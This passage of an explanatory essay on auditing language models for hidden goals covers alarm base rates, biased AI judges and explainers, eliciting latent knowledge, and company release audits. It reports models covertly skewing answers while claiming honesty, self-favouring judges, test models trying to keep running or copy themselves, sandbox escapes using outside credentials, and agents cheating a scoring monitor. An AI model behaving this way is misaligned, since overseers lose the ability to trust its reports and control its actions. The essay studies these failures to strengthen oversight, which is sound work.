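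This evaluation is less informative about hidden goals. It covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal, and an auditor with access to the model could find those by running it on the edited prompt. The shopping assistant's preference for supplier A comes from its training and may affect every conversation. If the preference came from a little extra training at the end, the supplier's name might show up in activations on unrelated text, as planted goals do. If it developed gradually throughout training, it may leave no such trace. Neither the studies of planted goals nor the study of prompt edits tested this case.

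Kane and colleagues' method has some evidence from natural behaviour. They train a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, because a model that already has the tendency should learn to show it more easily. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the parameters brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. The same approach did not bring out angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found in the model. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance, so they could use this method to test the claim about supplier A but not to come up with it.

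### How much a result should change one's mind

Even a good audit can produce mostly false alarms if hidden goals are rare. Assume that 2% of models have a hidden goal, that an audit detects 60% of them, and that it falsely accuses 10% of the rest. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be as follows:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 12 | 8 | 20 |
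| No hidden goal | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 2% to about 11%. Of the 890 models with a clean result, 8 have a hidden goal, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.9%. An alarm is strong evidence because it is six times as likely for a model with a hidden goal as for one without. But the initial probability is so low that a model that sets off the alarm still probably has no hidden goal.

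Reducing false accusations would make an alarm much more informative, while detecting more hidden goals would mainly improve the value of a clean result.

| Audit | Probability of a hidden goal after an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 60%, falsely accuses 10% | 11% | 0.9% |
| Detects 60%, falsely accuses 1% | 55% | 0.8% |
| Detects 90%, falsely accuses 10% | 16% | 0.2% |

After an alarm, the company should therefore investigate further before withdrawing the assistant. A second alarm from an audit with the same error rates would raise the probability from 11% to 42%, but only if the two audits' errors were independent. Running the same agent again would not be an independent check, because if supplier A simply offers the best value, the agent might mistake sensible recommendations for a secret preference on every run. Comparing prices or searching the training data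 would be a better second check.

### Which of these rates anyone has measured

Published studies mostly measure detection, using planted goals. Their detection rates cannot simply replace the 60% in the example. The AuditBench agent, for instance, submits guesses about every model, so if a guess counted as an alarm, every model would be accused and an alarm would leave the probability at 2%. An auditor needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to accuse a model, and the detection rate has to be measured with that rule.

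False accusations have received much less attention. AuditBench's main results cannot show how often they occur because every target had a planted behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues' audit included two harmless models and cleared both, but an audit that accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Li, Phuong and Tan found a false confession rate of at most 1%, but in tests where any secret objective was written in the prompt. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often their method raises false alarms or misses behaviours.

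A company could ask the auditor to run the whole procedure on models with no planted goal, without telling the agent which ones they are. If the auditor cleared all 29 of 29 such models, this would be reasonable evidence that the false-accusation rate is below 10%, because a procedure with a 10% rate would clear them all less than 5% of the time. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 1% would require clearing 299 out of 299. Some of these models might have hidden goals of their own, so the company should examine any accusation before counting it as false.

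None of these studies measures how many released models have a hidden goal, so the 2% in the example is a judgement, which should depend on what the company knows. If employees had already found that somebody rewarded sales from supplier A, 20% might be more reasonable. An alarm from the same audit would then raise the probability to 60%, and a clean result would lower it only to 10%.

An unknown detection rate makes a clean or nearly clean result especially hard to interpret. If an audit finds three faults, there are probably about five in total if it detects 60% of faults, but about fifty if it detects 6%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when the detection rate is unknown, an audit that adds newly found failures to those already known gives only an upper limit on how well aligned a system is. If detection gets worse as systems grow, the audited figure can stay the same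 while true alignment falls.

A score of zero may also mean that the model never noticed an opportunity to misbehave. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own audit, describes a scenario in which a model could copy itself elsewhere before being shut down. Several models scored zero because they did not realize the shutdown would interrupt their work. They never considered copying themselves, so their scores are not evidence that they would refrain from it.

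High scores need the same scrutiny. In the Beam audit, one model's rate of trying to keep itself running without permission came entirely from a single scenario. The developer also warns that these rates do not show that a model would succeed against real controls, or that it would behave the same way outside a test it might recognize as artificial.

When reading the transcripts, the auditor of the shopping assistant should check whether supplier A sold the product each customer asked for. If it did not, a neutral recommendation is not evidence of whether the assistant favours A, and the auditor should leave it out of the count.

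## How far an AI's account of another AI can be trusted

Three other AI systems may have shaped a report on the shopping assistant before it reaches the company: an agent that chose the questions, an explainer that described the activations, and a judge that decided which transcripts looked suspicious. Someone who reads only the report depends on all three.

### The explainer is as hard to understand as the target

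An NLA's verbalizer is a large language model, and nobody can say in detail how it turns an activation into a sentence. Using it to understand the assistant may therefore seem to explain one poorly understood model with another. Using a third model to explain the verbalizer would have the same problem.

People can measure how reliable a tool is without knowing how it works. A customs officer can't explain how a dog recognizes cocaine, but she can hide packets in 20 of 100 suitcases, then count how many the dog finds and how often it barks at the others. Auditing games test agents in much the same way if they include harmless models and count false alarms.

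A tool that scores well at finding planted goals may still miss natural ones, because the score applies only to similar cases. An activation oracle can also take its answer from the wording of the question, so the person who asks the questions should not know the answers.

A further problem is that language models can recognize a test. If an explainer works more carefully on what looks like a test, its score will overstate the accuracy of its ordinary work. A company could reduce this risk by mixing cases with known answers into the explainer's ordinary work without marking them.

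### Models with the same blind spots

An explainer is often a copy of its target with some extra training, and this similarity helped the NLA in the game with the invented Oxford paper. But the copy also inherits the target's mistakes. If training taught the shopping assistant that supplier A offers the best value, an explainer made from it might describe a biased recommendation as sensible advice, and a judge from the same model family might agree.

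*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about the explaining AI's values as well as its knowledge. The paper defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's wishes. The leakage is covert if neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning discloses it.

In one experiment, models estimated quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The researchers used each model's median answer as a threshold. They then told the model that the user had a bet with a friend. An estimate above the threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Another version swapped the causes. Both versions asked for the most accurate estimate, so an unbiased model's estimates should have favored the good cause about half the time.

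Suppose a model steers a share b of its answers to the good side, and the rest land there half the time. The total share on the good side is then

p = b + (1 − b)/2

which gives b = 2p − 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, b was about 0.8, which means that roughly 90% of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest value among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58% on the good side.

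The models differed in how much they disclosed. Qwen3.6 often wrote that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause, while Claude models usually wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one case where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept lowering its estimate of spots per giraffe until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest.

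For most commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. When they examined Opus 4.8's full reasoning, they found that it mentioned the influence even less often than the summaries did. An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning to find such a bias could easily miss it.

It is unclear why the models deny the bias. They may be trying to be accurate without noticing that they are wrong, or training may have punished such admissions. Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning affect the training rewards in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, which could have taught it to hide its reasons. But the same accident affected only about 0.1% of episodes for Opus 4.8 and even fewer for Opus 4.6, and neither was consistently less biased or more open than Opus 4.7. Betley and colleagues therefore doubt that the accident explains the denials.

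Other experiments tested whether models favour the company that made them. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

A model can also mislead by choosing which evidence to present. Users asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the new job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. An auditing agent could distort a report in the same way, by quoting only the transcripts that make the target look good. Checking the quotations would not reveal this, so a person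 would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts the agent left out.

These experiments do not show that models distort safety audits. The effects were often small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors. A model with no measured bias may lack the value in question. The researchers looked for value leakage that would make models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities and found none in current models. A Claude model classified how openly each model disclosed its bias. If it was lenient towards other Claude models, the problem would be larger than reported.

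### Judges that favour their own kind

Language-model judges score so many audits that even a small preference for their own model family could matter. Betley and colleagues tested for this preference by having two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, pick the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file given to the agents randomly attributed them to two Claude models and two GPT models. An unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time.

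Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. On questions about mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. On general questions, each agent preferred answers labelled with its own company's stronger model, but Codex showed no such preference on the proofs. In 500 runs per agent, neither told the user that the labels might have affected its choices.

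Telling the agents to load only the information needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An auditor should therefore remove the labels before the judge sees the file, instead of asking the judge to ignore them.

Anthropic has run a similar test on whole transcripts. It checked whether Claude models scored transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of that model). Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. That is too small to turn an alarming score into a reassuring one, though it could change the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

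Neither test measures shared blind spots. A judge could give the same score whatever the label and still miss a fault because it learned in training that the behaviour was normal.

The usual safeguard is to use judges and explainers from several companies, and to examine most closely the transcripts on which they disagree. This should reduce bias toward any one company. It works less well against errors from sources all the companies use, such as internet text. In the study of interviews from China, for example, models from different developers all overused the label "security". Agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as an NLA's description and the training records, is more convincing than agreement between models.

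### Reporting what a checker would believe

Even an explainer from another company needs training, and the training may reward the wrong thing. The 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The AI might represent internally that the diamond is gone, while the people have no idea.

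The people could train a "reporter", a model that reads the AI's internals and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would reward answers that match what they believe after careful checking. This could produce a direct translator, which finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

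| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | It is there | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Both reporters get full marks in the first two cases, so adding more cases like these cannot separate them. Adding cases like the third makes matters worse if people do not know the video is fake, because they would mark the direct translator wrong and the human simulator right, and training would then favour the simulator. Leaving out cases where people feel unsure does not help, because a good fake leaves them confident.

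An explainer for the shopping assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose reviewers reward it for describing the assistant's motives correctly, but cannot see that the assistant favours supplier A. The explainer would receive a higher reward for reporting that the assistant's goal is to find the best laptop than for reporting the bias.

The best available reply is to create cases in which the investigators know the truth but an ordinary observer would be fooled. For example, they could stage a theft with a faked video and see what the reporter says. The secret-word tests are similar, because a person reading the transcript is unlikely to guess a word the model never states. Activation oracles named the word anyway, so they were doing more than predicting what such a reader would believe.

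But staged cases cannot settle the question completely, because a reporter could learn to say what the investigators who staged the theft would believe. It would then pass every staged test but fail when a thief fooled the investigators too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still counts eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

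### When a measure becomes a target

If developers use a measure to train a model, the score can improve because the model has improved or because the measure no longer detects the fault, and the score alone does not show which. The same problem occurs in milder forms when nobody trains on the measure directly. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit result, it will tend to pick one whose faults the audit misses.

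One remedy is to keep a separate measure that developers do not use to train the model or choose between versions. If the training measure improves and the separate one does not, they have reason to distrust the improvement. But the separate measure becomes a little less independent each time they change the model in response to it, so they will eventually need a new one.

### How companies use these accounts when they release a model

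Anthropic judges a new model's behaviour mainly with an automated audit that works much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same outside summary, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. The model that questions the target can invent the results of the target's actions or restart a conversation. A judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 qualities, such as honesty.

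Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports that the September 2026 audit of Claude Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes overall that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

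That judgement does not follow directly from the audit scores. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), to which the system card refers, sets out eight claims. One is that a severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. The four grounds for this claim are the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" given the alignment assessment and "very unlikely" given all four grounds. The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is weaker if several of the grounds share a blind spot. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

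Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving Anthropic's models during cybersecurity evaluations. Shortly before, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. Both findings can be true, because the audit compares how models behave in the scenarios it covers, and the incidents raised doubts about how they behave elsewhere. A record audit score is therefore weak evidence that the overall risk has fallen.

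Internal readings have mostly helped Anthropic decide how far to trust behavioural results. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of the NLA's readings, although Claude never mentioned a test. For Mythos Preview, *Section 4a* of the outside summary reports such signs in about 29% of audit transcripts, based on evidence from the model's internals.

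Internal evidence that a model suspects it is being tested matters if the model would have behaved differently without that suspicion. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment on this. When the company suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, and other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist with misuse somewhat more often in real use than the tests suggested.

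The problem has grown since then. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged the risk low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

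But Mythos 5.2 was also the recent Claude model that most often said it suspected a test. Its lower escape rate could mean that it respects limits better or that it recognizes traps more often. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, interpretability research and outside testers. Comparing escape rates in transcripts with and without signs of suspicion would give a first indication of which explanation is right, though a model may be suspicious without showing it.

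Outside testers do not necessarily check a developer's conclusion about its model's alignment. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, with ten working days of access for its capability tests. It examined how far the model could speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. The UK AI Security Institute and a company called Frontier Design also tested Mythos 5.2. Readers of a system card should check what each outside tester examined before treating its involvement as support for the whole assessment.

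Anthropic also asks Claude to review its work. The August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and the table of contents of an Anthropic system card lists Claude's review of the alignment assessment. A model may well find gaps in an argument that people missed, and people can check each one. Its approval is much weaker evidence, given the bias towards Anthropic that Betley and colleagues measured.

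People still make the final judgement, and it is not always clear what would change it. thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has reached a new level of risk, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says METR also questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk is low. A company could answer this criticism by stating before an audit which results would delay the release.

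### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems have also begun to repair the faults that audits find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of another model. Their study covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. The main experiments targeted small, openly available models.

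For each fault, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it, without results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions as training data. The automated researcher then trained the target for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored the target, and the cycle repeated.

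The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program takes the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so the combined score is zero if any benchmark does not improve at all. A method also fails if it clearly damages the target's general abilities.

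For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing reduced the faults in nearly all comparisons using Petri, and the improvements carried over to larger models. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize, as one would expect when a single measure becomes a target.

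The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison is unfair, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as fair. The people could not test an idea and improve it, while the agents could do so many times. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. Finally, on three of the seven faults, every human idea scored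 zero or failed the check on general abilities. The result shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour for the language model compared with $150 for a person, but not that they have better ideas.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it had imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents ran on Opus 4.8, which also reviewed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that this model does not recognize. People and a model from another company could estimate how much it missed by inspecting a random sample of the remaining methods.

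In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet's best solution reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, close to the released version's 72%. The audit was both the target of the work and the measure of success. The result also provides little evidence about faults outside the ten.

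All this work depends on having a way to score the result. Chen and colleagues note that automated researchers have nothing to work towards if nobody has built a benchmark for a fault because it is new or rare. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous where people cannot judge the results well, because errors then pass unnoticed. The company could build a benchmark for the shopping assistant's preference for supplier A and have agents look for a remedy, but only if an audit first exposes the preference.
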